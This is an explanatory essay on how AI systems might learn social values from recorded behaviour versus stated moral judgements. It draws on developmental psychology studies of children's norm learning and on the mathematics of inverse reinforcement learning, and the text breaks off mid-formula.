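# Learning social values from observed behaviour and from stated moral judgements

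## What is the difference between learning values from behaviour and from stated judgements?

People who build AI systems often want them to respect a community's values. They can write these values down as rules or have the system learn them from data about people. The two main kinds of data are observed behaviour and stated judgements. Observed behaviour is a record of what people did in a situation, without any judgement of whether it was right. A stated judgement is a person's answer about what is right, wrong, acceptable or preferable in a described situation.

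Two cooks share a kitchen. One has onions within reach, and the other is slower because he has to cross the room for them. A log of one evening shows that while the slower cook stood at an empty pot, the faster cook picked up an onion, carried it to the shared counter and left it there. The log also shows that the slower cook's soup was ready sooner as a result, and the faster cook's was late. The next week, the faster cook writes in a survey about working life, "It is good to help a slower colleague."

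The log entry records a situation, an action and a result. It shows that the faster cook gave up time to help, and a few hundred such entries would show how often the cook helps and whether the help stops on busy nights. The entry doesn't record the motive, so the cook may have been kind, wanted a favour back, or noticed the manager at the door. It also doesn't mark helping as better than ignoring the colleague, which would be recorded in the same form.

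The survey answer both describes an action and judges it. The word "good" expresses approval, which the log does not record, and the sentence applies even to kitchens the cook has never entered. A machine with only this sentence could classify helping as good, but it could not determine how much delay to the soup the help would justify. The phrase "a slower colleague" also omits why the colleague is slow, which many people would want to know before answering. And the cook gave up nothing by writing the sentence, so it is weak evidence that the cook passes onions.

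The log resembles the data in *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), for which the researchers recorded people playing a cooking game and cut the recordings into short traces. A trace starts when the player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it down, either on a "cooperation bridge" where another cook can take it or in the player's own pot. The learning program receives each moment of the trace as 18 numbers, including the player's distance from the stove and whether an onion lies on the bridge. None of these numbers represents a motive, and the researchers acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, not what players believed or intended. They labelled traces "altruistic" or "non-altruistic" according to where the player put the onion, without any judgement from the players.

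### The basic terms

A norm is a rule about how to behave that members of a group follow and expect each other to follow. Without that expectation, a shared behaviour is only a habit, as when every cook drinks coffee at ten but nobody minds if one doesn't. Passing onions is a norm if the other cooks grumble about one who never does it. Some writers use the word more loosely. Olson, in a 2022 paper on machine ethics, applies it to any attitude of the form "X ought to be the case", which a person could hold alone.

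A value is something a person or group gives weight to when choosing, such as fairness or the welfare of others. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar definition, "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour". It assigns each value $v$ a function $A_v$ that scores every option, with higher scores for options that accord better with that value. Passing the onion might score high on helpfulness and low on speed. People also differ in how they trade one value against another, so these scores alone do not determine what to do.

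A descriptive claim is about what people do or think, and a normative claim is about what they ought to do. "Most cooks here pass onions" is descriptive. So is "most cooks here think one should pass onions", although it is about a moral opinion. The cook who fills in the survey makes a normative claim, but a researcher can conclude from the answer only that this cook gave it. It is easy to forget that a dataset of a million answers also shows only what people answered.

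The remaining terms come from machine learning. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions that a machine learns from, such as the onion trace. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and a learning agent tries to get as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works back from observed behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. A University of Washington news release about the cooking-game study uses tennis as an example. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot gets a reward when it scores a point. In IRL, the robot watches professionals play and infers that they are trying to score points. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues. Today's chatbots are language models with further training.

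Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, but papers define it differently. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) counts behaviour as aligned when humans consider it acceptable by their moral or social values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) defines alignment by whether a system's behaviour reflects what matters to its users, who may not agree with the wider public. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The 79% is approximate, since the readers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined the term. Even so, much of the field seems to have replaced what people value with what they prefer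 without arguing for the change.

### Where the contrast comes from

To explain what was new in their approach, Oliveira and colleagues contrasted it with two projects that used stated judgements. The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and Delphi is a system that learned to predict people's everyday moral judgements. The researchers described Moral Machine participants as making explicit value judgements and Delphi's data as "descriptive judgments" of scenarios. Their own agents were meant to learn values as a child does, "implicitly from observation and interactions with people in their culture". Andrew Meltzoff, a developmental psychologist and co-author, said in the university's release that the values children learn are "more 'caught' than 'taught'".

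By the definitions above, the Moral Machine and Delphi both rest on stated judgements. Children learn from behaviour by watching others, but adults also tell them to share, which is testimony (being told by others what is right or wrong). The agents in the cooking study had only recordings to learn from and received no testimony.

Economists have long made a similar distinction between revealed preferences, which they infer from choices, and stated preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested the two as ways of instructing an AI agent. The analysis covered 267 people, who each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, another received the instructions, and both predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.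 The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions was right 71% of the time. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

Instructions written by an AI predicted about as well as the choices did, so the information could be put into words, but people had trouble doing it. The test does favour behaviour, though, because it measured success by how well later choices were predicted. If a person regretted those choices and wrote down a better rule, the test would have counted the rule as a failure. This hardly matters for lotteries, but it might matter a great deal for moral conduct, since people sometimes act in ways they think wrong.

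### From Turing's child machine to bottom-up learning

The comparison with a child dates back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of simulating an adult's mind directly. Turing's aim was a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, and it did not involve morality.

Turing named three things that shape an adult mind: its state at birth, its education, and other experience "not to be described as education". His proposal for a child machine covers only the first two, as the child program and the education process. The omitted experience would presumably have included watching how the neighbours behave, so the machine learns by being taught and mostly misses the values that Meltzoff calls "caught".

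To teach the machine, Turing began with rewards and punishments. The machine would be built so that events shortly before a punishment signal became less likely to recur, and events before a reward signal became more likely to recur. These signals are a simple form of sanction, a reaction that rewards or punishes conduct. Turing tried this on a small machine and taught it a few things, but did not consider the experiment really successful.

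Turing also saw that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. In modern terms, each yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, so $n$ signals can single out one possibility among at most $2^n$. Twenty signals distinguish about a million possibilities, far fewer than the ways a person could act during an evening in a kitchen. Turing's own example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. He proposed adding "unemotional" channels, above all a language in which the teacher could give orders. The first sketch of a machine brought up like a child therefore already relied on testimony, because rewards and punishments alone were too slow.

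The vocabulary for sorting such proposals came from philosophers of machine ethics. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach discussed top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies for designing artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents. Wallach, Allen and Franklin, in *Consciousness and Ethics* (2011), credit James Gips in 1991 and a paper by Allen and others in 2000 with introducing the top-down and bottom-up strategies, and the later work with setting out the limits of each and proposing hybrids.

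*Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) gives the clearest definitions of top-down and bottom-up systems. In a top-down system, an ethical theory such as utilitarianism or the golden rule controls how the whole system evaluates an action. In a bottom-up system, the agent explores, learns and is rewarded for praiseworthy behaviour, and any goal is "an ideal to be discovered".

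Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, pointed out that top-down design is difficult because philosophers' principles often give incompatible recommendations or none, and because the consequences of any action continue without limit, so no computer can add them all up. They thought that an approach modelled on how children develop a sense of morality might be the most practicable, though they noted that this process is not very reliable at producing moral human beings.

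The kitchen log and the survey answer are both bottom-up data, but later authors have tended to define "bottom-up" by the kind of data they had in mind. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) defines it as machines learning by observing human behaviour in actual situations. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes it as learning from enough correctly labelled data, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) as training on large collections of human moral judgements, with Delphi as the example. When an author claims that bottom-up learning works or fails, the reader has to check which kind of data the author means.

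Designers still influence what a "bottom-up" system learns, because they decide whom to record and which questions to ask. In the cooking study, the researchers picked the 18 numbers by hand, so the machine could not learn any consideration that had no number.

### Data that fall between an act and a verdict

Some data are hard to classify as either behaviour or stated judgement. Suppose a third cook frowns at a colleague who keeps all the onions. The frown is behaviour that a camera could record, but unlike passing an onion, it also conveys a judgement of someone's conduct. An advantage over a survey answer is that the frown happens on the spot, where showing disapproval may have bad consequences for the cook. But it is ambiguous, because the cook may have been frowning at the heat.

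Stories also mix behaviour with judgement. Hromada (2015), in *Narrative fostering of morality in artificial agents*, proposed using them to develop moral competence in machines. A story contains situations, actions and results, as a log of behaviour does, but an author made them up and can arrange the ending so that a selfish character suffers. A machine that treats the story as a demonstration will learn from conduct that never took place, but it can learn what the author, or the culture that kept retelling the story, thought of such conduct.

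The distinction matters most in practice for a common way of training language models, in which a person reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Researchers disagree about what sort of evidence this choice provides. Smart and colleagues trace the practice to revealed preference theory, which holds that one can infer what people want from what they do. Yet a 2022 OpenAI paper that they quote, by Ouyang and others, describes the result as alignment to the "stated preferences" of a particular group, mostly the company's own labellers and researchers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) likewise refers to "stated pairwise comparisons". "Stated" seems the better description. Picking a reply is an act, but the person is assessing a text and does not have to live with the outcome, so the choice is closer to a survey answer than to everyday behaviour.

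There is a way to treat all of these as one kind of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), model each piece of human feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$. Each option corresponds to some course of events, written $\psi(c)$, and the person is more likely to choose an option the higher its reward $r$:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

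The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the option they value more. If passing the onion is worth one unit more than keeping it and these are the only options, a cook with $\beta = 1$ passes it 73% of the time. With $\beta = 3$ the cook passes it 95% of the time, and with $\beta = 0$, 50%. A machine uses the formula in reverse, observing the choices and inferring the rewards that make them likely.

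For a demonstration, $C$ contains everything the cook could have done. For a comparison, it contains two courses of events, and for a person deciding whether to press a robot's off switch, it contains pressing and not pressing. Jeon and colleagues fit rewards and punishments into the same scheme, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still builds on it. A general verdict such as "it is good to help" is harder to fit, because it corresponds to a class of actions in many kitchens and someone has to decide which actions belong to that class.

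The scheme assumes that people choose according to the same reward the machine is trying to learn. A cook who passes onions only while the manager is watching violates this assumption, and so does a survey respondent who wants to look kind. Under the formula, both would count as evidence of concern for the slower colleague.

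## How do children learn the norms around them?

The cooking-game study compared its program to a child who picks up values by watching. Psychologists have tested most of the steps a child would need to do this, from noticing that someone is upset to behaving like the adults in their community. Children learn a lot by watching, but in most of the experiments they also had information that a log of behaviour leaves out.

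### Distress and imitation

Newborns already react to other babies' distress. In *Moral Learning*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols (2026) describes a 1971 experiment in which Simner played newborns recordings of another newborn crying, a five-month-old crying, a synthetic cry and equally loud white noise. The babies cried notably more at the other newborn than at the other sounds, and independent groups later replicated the result. A baby who cries along may only be upset, but when Hay, Nash and Pederson (1981) observed six-month-olds whose companion had begun to cry or fuss, few became distressed. The babies tended to look concerned, and often leaned towards the other baby, gestured or touched it. These findings don't show that babies know a norm against hurting people, but they do show that babies react to a victim's cry. A learning program has such a reaction only if somebody builds it in.

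*The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) reviews evidence that infants begin to copy simple actions with objects at 9 to 12 months and soon become selective about what they copy. In a 1998 experiment, infants of 14 to 18 months copied an adult's deliberate actions more than similar-looking accidents. So these infants were already distinguishing actions by the person's intention, which a log of behaviour alone would not record.

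Older children also copy steps that contribute nothing to the result, which psychologists call over-imitation. A child who copied only the useful steps would never pick up customs that have no visible point. But copying alone doesn't show that a child sees a right way to act, because the child may not mind when someone else does it differently.

### From one action to a rule for everyone

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, therefore tested whether children would object. They ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds in a German city. In the second, an adult pulled junk out of a trash bag, laughed at it, and did something pointless with it, such as dragging a piece of bark across the table with a branch. A puppet that had been "asleep" then moved the bark in a different way, with the same result. Some children had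 seen the adult turn to them and say "Look!" before acting. Others had watched a stranger at the next table do the same thing, either on purpose or by accident, saying "Oops!" in the accidental case. The first experiment was similar, except that the objects came from the adult's own bag and some looked like proper tools. Each child had four chances to protest.

| What the child saw | Average protests out of 4, objects from the adult's bag | Average protests out of 4, junk from the trash bag |
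|---|---|---|
| Adult demonstrates to the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Stranger acts on purpose | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Stranger acts by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Children protested more after an intentional action than after an accident. Whether the adult had addressed them made no detectable difference, although 16 children per group is too few to rule out a modest one. Nobody had told the children that there was a right way to move bark, so they must have come up with the rule themselves.

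But the protest rates were low, and the researchers thought some children might have been too shy to speak up. "Protest" also included telling on the puppet or showing it the first method, so a child could be counted as protesting without using a word like "right" or "must". The researchers accepted that children cannot treat every intentional action as a rule. The actions in the study were arbitrary and had no obvious purpose, so a child could conclude that this is just how one does it. Passing an onion to a slower cook has an obvious purpose, so the finding may not carry over to helping.

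Children also infer what members of a group should do from what the group does. Roberts, Gelman and Ho told children and adults about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways, such as which toys they played with. They then asked what people thought of a Hibble who played with the Glerks' toys. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* reports that children between 4 and 13 thought individuals should behave like the rest of their group and that it was bad not to. The tendency weakened with age, and adults did not make the same judgements. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* repeated the test in mainland China and found the tendency there too, though not in exactly the same form.

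One explanation is that people attribute a custom to the qualities of the things involved. Tworek and Cimpian give the example of roses on Valentine's Day. Someone who thinks people give roses because roses are beautiful, and overlooks history and advertising, will easily conclude that giving roses is good. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported this account.

Adults may still judge whether a behaviour is acceptable partly by how common it seems. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) cites a survey in 30 European countries in which people who thought a questionable behaviour was common, such as paying cash to avoid tax, also tended to find it easier to justify. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because people who approve of something assume that others do it too.

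Children go from a descriptive claim about what people do to a normative one about what people should do, without any argument. This makes learning fast, and it probably helps children pick up prejudice from adults. The "should" is not in the data, so a machine given the same observations would draw the same conclusion only if its designers had built in the same inference.

### When someone else breaks the rule

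The puppet method came from the 2008 study by Rakoczy and colleagues, which tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. An adult taught each child made-up games. In one, "daxing", the player pushes a block across a board with a wooden bat until it drops into a gutter. The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control version, the adult presented both ways of moving the block as equally good, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

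Three-year-olds objected in normative language ("It does not go like this!") more often when tilting was a mistake. Two-year-olds also objected more often in that case, but mostly with plain instructions such as "Take the stick!"

In a follow-up, 24 more three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks. Max then built with the blocks instead of following the rules, after saying either that he was joining the game or that he would rather build. The children protested much more when he had said he was joining the game. His movements were identical in both cases, so a record of the movements alone could not have shown which ones broke a rule.

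It is less clear how much this tells us about social norms. The adult had taught the rules, so the experiment shows that children enforce rules they have been taught, not that they can learn them by watching. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) questions how much the protests reveal about early normative understanding. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* goes further and argues that rules which define a game are not social norms at all. A child who tells Max that he isn't daxing may be correcting him as they would correct a wrong word, without thinking that he has let anybody down. This seems a fair objection to using the games as evidence about morality. It only partly applies to the junk experiment, which had no game to define, but dragging bark is not a moral matter either.

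### Sharing, and when cultures diverge

Sharing is closer to what the cooking study tried to teach, and Meltzoff, who co-wrote that study, has also studied it in infants. *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020) tested whether 19-month-olds would give fruit to an unfamiliar adult. The adult dropped a piece of fruit onto a tray, apparently by accident, and tried to reach it but couldn't. Of 24 infants, 14 picked up the fruit and handed it over. In a comparison group, the adult threw the fruit down on purpose and did not reach for it, and only 1 of 24 infants gave it back. The researchers repeated the test with infants whose parents had brought them in just before a meal or snack. Of these, 9 of 24 gave fruit to the reaching adult, and none of the 24 in the comparison group did.

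Nobody asked the infants for the fruit or thanked them for it. Of the 23 who gave any, 10 gave up every piece. Infants with siblings gave more often, as did those from cultural backgrounds that psychologists class as valuing connection to the group more. The researchers urged caution about the sibling and cultural effects because the sample was small.

More than half of the infants who saw the adult reaching gave nothing. The adult had held the fruit first, so some of the infants who gave it up may have been returning something its owner had dropped. That would still be helpful, but a smaller sacrifice than giving away their own food. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of this field, concludes that young children start out markedly selfish and that sharing varies a great deal within and between cultures. It also notes that adults press children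 hard to share once they reach preschool age.

Differences between cultures become clear later in childhood. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies, including Berlin, Phoenix and the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania. Each person chose either to take two rewards or to take one and give one to an absent stranger. About 54% of the American adults chose to share, against about 20% of the Hadza and of the Shuar in Ecuador. Children's choices began to resemble those of adults in their own society after about age 8, and the relationship was statistically reliable from about age 10.

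Before choosing, everyone watched a video of a local adult talking about the two options. In the standard version, the adult said that both were OK. In six of the societies, other children heard that sharing was right and keeping was wrong, or the reverse. The message in favour of sharing had a reliable effect from about age 6 or 7, and by age 4 in Berlin and Phoenix. Younger children had passed comprehension questions about the video, but Silk and House write in *How to become good* that the norm left most of them unaffected. Children evidently know a norm before they are willing to give something up to follow it.

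The study could not establish that children absorb the behaviour around them, though its results are often taken to show this. House and colleagues had also asked adults in seven societies whether the message for sharing or the one for keeping was "more correct". Older children's choices matched both these stated judgements and the adults' conduct. When the researchers put both into one model, neither had a reliable effect of its own, because the data could not separate them. Adults in Phoenix shared only about half the time but were much more likely to call sharing correct. Data from more communities with such a gap between conduct and judgement would help to show whether children follow what adults do or what they approve of.

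There is better evidence that older children can work out local customs without instruction. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) showed 99 children aged 9 to 11 a slideshow of an unfamiliar "Neighborhood X". Some saw residents doing things like cleaning up graffiti, and others saw them doing things like spraying it. The children then estimated how many people there would do each of five things, such as recycling or littering. The two groups' estimates differed sharply, even for behaviours that had not appeared in the slides. Children who expected better conduct in Neighborhood X gave more to a child there in a sharing game, although the slides had contained nothing about giving. Their willingness to help the experimenters with a later task depended mostly on the norms they saw in their own neighbourhoods.

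A few minutes of looking at slides changed how children behaved towards one place, and the effect was limited to that place. But the slides only showed them how people in Neighborhood X behave. Like other nine-year-olds, they had already learned elsewhere that cleaning up graffiti is better than spraying it.

The number of people a child watches also seems to matter when sharing means giving something up. Schroeder and colleagues describe experiments in which children aged 4 to 8 shared more after watching two or three people share, but not after watching one person do it repeatedly. Children learned the rule about bark from just one stranger with a branch, perhaps because they didn't have to give anything up to follow it.

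### How a few violations can fix the scope of a rule

A child who knows a rule exists still has to work out what it covers. Many moral rules forbid causing a harm but not letting it happen, and adults rarely explain the difference. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that learners can learn this distinction by ordinary statistical reasoning, using the size principle. When several rules fit the examples, this principle favours the one that covers the fewest cases.

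Suppose a narrow rule forbids 4 kinds of act, all ways of damaging other people's things, such as tearing or scribbling on them. A broad rule covers 12 kinds, the same 4 plus 8 ways of letting damage happen, such as leaving a friend's book out in the rain. The child learns of three violations, and all of them are of the first 4 kinds. If each example is equally likely to be any of the kinds a rule covers, then a rule covering $k$ kinds gives any particular series of $n$ examples a probability of $(1/k)^n$. The narrow rule therefore makes these three examples more likely by a factor of

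$$\frac{(1/4)^3}{(1/12)^3} = \left(\frac{12}{4}\right)^3 = 27$$

A child who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should believe the narrow one with probability 75% after one example, 90% after two, and about 96% (27/28) after three. The same reasoning applies to guessing whether someone is rolling a four-sided or a twelve-sided die. Three rolls in a row of four or less would be a strange coincidence if the die had twelve sides.

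The child's conclusion also depends on prior beliefs. If the child had first thought the broad rule nine times as likely as the narrow one, the same three examples would raise the probability of the narrow rule to only 75%. A single scolding for the book left in the rain would eliminate the narrow rule.

The factor of 27 also depends on the examples being a random sample of everything the rule forbids. If a parent instead comments on whatever a sibling happens to do, and the sibling never leaves books outside, both rules predict the three scoldings equally well and the odds stay even. Real families are probably somewhere between these two cases.

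People do seem to generalise narrowly. *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants saw examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule by causing some outcome. They applied the rule to other ways of causing outcomes, but not to failures to prevent them. According to *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017), a single example was enough, which is fewer than the size principle alone would suggest, at least with the numbers above. People may have an innate bias towards rules about acts. The 2017 paper proposes instead that they expect a new rule to be about acts because they have noticed that most rules they know are. Its three studies indicate that people can form such expectations from examples, so the bias could be learned, but the studies don't rule out an innate one.

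The principle could also explain why some moral rules apply only within a group. Nichols mentions that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. If every theft that a Mbuti child hears condemned has a Mbuti victim, the narrower rule will look more probable, and the child can learn it without disliking outsiders.

Nichols's account assumes that the child knows which acts are violations. If everyone around the child obeys a rule, the child sees no violations, and when somebody breaks it, the act looks like any other until someone reacts. That reaction, whether a scolding, a frown or an explanation, is always a sanction or testimony. The account therefore fits poorly with the idea that children learn values by watching conduct alone.

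### What adults tell children

Adults supply much of this information, often without meaning to teach. Heyes describes them as "leaking" their attitudes through emotional behaviour and casual remarks. For example, when Western parents discuss a picture book with their children, they cite fairness more often as a reason to help members of one's own group than as a reason to help outsiders. Adults can also encourage giving deliberately from an early age. Kalahari San parents encourage eight-month-olds who hand objects to others, nearly a year younger than the infants Barragan and colleagues tested with fruit. Infants who give unprompted in the laboratory at 19 months may already have been asked to give many times at home.

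In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half were more willing to go along with a six-year-old girl's choice when she presented it as a norm than when she presented it as what she liked. The younger children may have been deferring to her age.

Children don't always need to hear the word "should" to learn a norm. Schroeder and colleagues report a study of American children aged four to nine, in which the experimenter said either how much a child should give or how much most children give. In both versions, generous figures led to more giving than selfish ones. In the second version the children heard only about behaviour, but this is still testimony because they did not see the behaviour themselves. Observed behaviour and what people say mix in this way constantly in everyday life, which makes it hard to say what children would learn from either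 alone.

### What children bring to the task

Some researchers, known as nativists, think that children can learn norms so quickly because they have innate mechanisms that evolved for it. In Sripada and Stich's version, as Heyes describes it, one mechanism detects signs that a norm exists and infers its content. Another stores the norm, motivates the child to follow it and produces the urge to punish people who break it. The content comes from the local culture, which may, for example, allow or forbid marriage between cousins. Nativists point out that every society has norms, that norms matter for survival and cooperation, that children follow and enforce them early, and that people obey them even when nobody is watching.

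Heyes finds this nativist argument unconvincing. Reading is widespread and important too, yet it is far too recent for humans to have evolved a special mechanism for it. Early development would be good evidence only if children knew more about norms than their surroundings could have taught them, and nativists have not shown this. Heyes proposes that general learning processes, which other animals share, explain much of how children learn norms. In brain studies, for instance, learning that other people agreed with one's opinion activated the same reward system as food or money. On this view, children learn to reason more explicitly about norms through contact with other people, somewhat as they learn to read.

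Heyes's criticism of the nativists' evidence is strong, but it doesn't show that there are no innate mechanisms. Her alternative also includes inherited learning processes, and Nichols's statistical learner starts with concepts of agent, intention and cause. Neither the nativist account nor Heyes's is much help to someone who wants to train a machine on recordings so that it learns as a child does, because the machine would lack the innate mechanisms that nativists propose or the years of social contact that Heyes's account requires.

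Scholars also disagree about whether moral rules differ in kind from conventional ones. Interviewers have found that preschoolers treat a convention, such as not taking a bath in one's clothes, as easier to change and more dependent on the setting than a moral rule. Nichols lists several explanations for how some norms come to seem moral, including testimony, innate knowledge and emotional resonance, and also the view that there is no real distinction to explain. Marriage rules show why the two kinds of rule are hard to tell apart. People in parts of Korea absolutely forbid marriage between first cousins, while people in Saudi Arabia permit it. The rule varies like a convention, but people who hold it may not regard it as one.

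Observing behaviour alone does little to help children make this distinction. In a well-behaved nursery, nobody hits anyone and nobody bathes fully dressed, so both would be absent from a record of behaviour. A child who has seen someone cry after being hit has a reason to treat the two differently. Even so, Rakoczy and colleagues suggest that very young children may understand that there is a right way to do something before they understand that the rule could have been different.

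### Finding out by trying

Children also act on the world to see what happens. This is central to the psychologist Alison Gopnik's argument about AI. In a 2023 paper, Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy argued that language models, like libraries, are good at passing on what people already know, while children can also discover new things by exploring and testing their ideas. Gopnik (2026) returns to the comparison in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* with three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child.

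The argument that AI cannot discover anything new is now out of date as a general claim, but it is more persuasive about how children learn norms. A two-year-old who drops a spoon, looks at a parent's face and drops it again is finding out whether there is a rule and how seriously the parent takes it. The agents in the cooking study learned from finished recordings, so they could not keep an onion and see how others reacted. A machine could in principle be free to experiment in this way, but it would still need people who reacted to what it did.

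Children absorb norms by observation, if observation includes seeing how people react to each other and hearing what they say about it. It is much less certain that children absorb norms by watching conduct alone. The junk experiment comes closest to testing this. The children protested only about one in five of the puppet's departures from a deliberate action, and the rule required no sacrifice from anyone. They had also spent three years with people who praised and scolded them, and may have learned from that to look for rules. Meltzoff may still be right that children pick up more of their values than they are taught, but none of these experiments measured the proportion.

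## How can a machine infer values from what people do?

The agents in the cooking study used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn from recordings of play. The mathematics of IRL shows fairly precisely what can and can't be inferred about people's values from a record of their behaviour.

### Actions, rewards and policies

IRL treats behaviour as a series of steps. At each step the world is in a state $s$, such as "onion in hand, colleague's pot empty". The person takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The reward function gives the step a number, $r(s,a)$. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability of taking each action in each state. The person is supposed to follow a policy that makes the expected total

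$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

as large as possible. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If it is 0.9, a soup finished ten steps from now is worth about a third of a soup finished now.

A designer can easily write a reward function for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. Writing one for scrambling an egg is much harder. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses the egg example to explain why researchers turned to IRL.

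In imitation learning, the program doesn't infer a reward. It treats the recorded action in each state as the correct one and learns to choose the same actions. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list two early successes, the driving system ALVINN in 1989 and a program that learned to fly a flight simulator in 1992. One reason to prefer IRL, according to the slides, is that a reward function is often a much shorter description of a task than the policy. For example, "Get the soup finished" is much shorter than a list of what to do from every position in the kitchen.

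A reward can also remain useful when the situation changes. If someone moves the shared counter, a program that has copied the cook's steps will carry onions to where the counter used to be, but one that has inferred the goal can plan a new route. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 test of this kind with a simulated four-legged robot. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a program trained to imitate failed completely, while one that had inferred a reward developed a new crawling gait.

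### Choosing among the rewards that fit

According to the McGill slides, Kalman posed a version of the problem for control engineering in 1964. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its modern form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They first described the set of all reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. A reward function belongs to this set if, in every state, the person's action leads to at least as much expected reward as any alternative.

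This set always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action equally good and so makes whatever the person did optimal. Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the rewards. They looked for ones under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, added a penalty that favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the designers, and the observed behaviour doesn't show that people care about only a few things.

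Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine can perform about as well as an expert without discovering the expert's true reward. Suppose that a list of features $f$ describes each state, for example whether an onion is on the counter, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot f$. The expected reward of a policy is then $w$ multiplied by the expected totals of the features. If the machine's behaviour produces the same expected totals as the expert's, it receives the same expected reward whatever the weights are. The method can therefore reproduce the expert's performance, but it does not necessarily reveal what the expert values.

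Many different policies can produce the same totals, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the one that shows no preferences beyond those needed to match the totals. This leads to a formula in which a whole course of action $\zeta$ is exponentially more likely the higher its reward:

$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)}$$

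Here $f_\zeta$ is the total of the features along the course of action. Dividing by $Z(w)$, the sum of the numerator over all possible courses of action, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Jeon and colleagues' formula for human feedback has the same form.

The options are whole courses of action rather than single steps, which affects the probability each one gets. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, two of which start along the same road. Their formula gives each route a probability of one third. An earlier method applied the exponential rule separately at each junction, which gave the route with its own road 50% and the other two 25% each. A program using that method could wrongly infer a preference from the layout of the roads.

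They tested the formula on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs had recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The program described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips. For each of the remaining 7,403 trips, it used the starting point and destination to predict the route. On average, its prediction matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a program that always predicted the fastest route. The improvement is modest, and the drivers evidently chose their routes mostly to arrive quickly.

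Rawat and Rust report that a 2024 Google Maps project used IRL to learn route preferences from 110 million trips, and that its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. They believe this is the largest published use of IRL outside the laboratory.

### How the fitting works

The program starts with a guess at the weights and improves it step by step. In each step it compares how often each feature appeared in the recordings with how often the formula says it should appear:

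$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left(\tilde f - E_w[f]\right)$$

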